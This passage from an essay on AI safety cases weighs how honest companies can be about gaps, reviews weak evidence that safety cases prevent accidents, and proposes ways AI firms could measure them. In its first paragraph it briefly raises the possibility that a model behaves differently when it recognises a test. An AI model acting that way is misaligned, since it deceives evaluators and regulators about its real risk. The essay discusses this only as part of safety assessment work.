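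A company that can't yet show that the risk is low could still publish an incomplete case that is honest about its gaps. It might write that it has good evidence about novices, weak evidence about organised groups, and no way to rule out that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Regulators and customers could make better decisions with that document than with a confident case that hides the gaps. But the company would have less reason to be honest if publishing a gap meant losing customers to a competitor that published nothing.

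### Evidence that safety cases improve safety

Industries have long used safety cases, but there is little evidence that they reduce accidents. The engineer Nancy Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases gave opinions or advice on how to write them, and few examined whether they worked. She also worried that people who argue for a system's safety tend to overlook evidence against it.

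The British offshore industry's record doesn't prove that safety cases work. Operators have had to write them since 1992, and there has been no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha in British waters since then, but such disasters are rare even without safety cases. If they happened on average once every 25 years, a gap of 34 years would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator after Piper Alpha and made other changes, so any improvement can't be credited to safety cases alone.

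The Nimrod is evidence in the other direction, but it is a single accident involving a badly done safety case. It shows that having the document isn't enough. We can't tell from it how many accidents better safety cases have prevented, because inquiries examine only the accidents that happened.

The closest statistical evidence that safety cases work is an estimated 20% reduction in injuries and illnesses at workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001. But that standard didn't require a structured argument that a system was safe. The result gives some reason to think that organised safety work helps, but it is very weak evidence for safety cases in particular.

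AI companies could produce better evidence fairly quickly, because they release models every few months and can measure frequent failures. Each company could record what its safety case predicted, for example that testers would need at least a third of a day per request, and compare the prediction with what outsiders found in the months after release. It could also record how often writing the case uncovered faults that ordinary testing had missed, and whether anyone fixed them.
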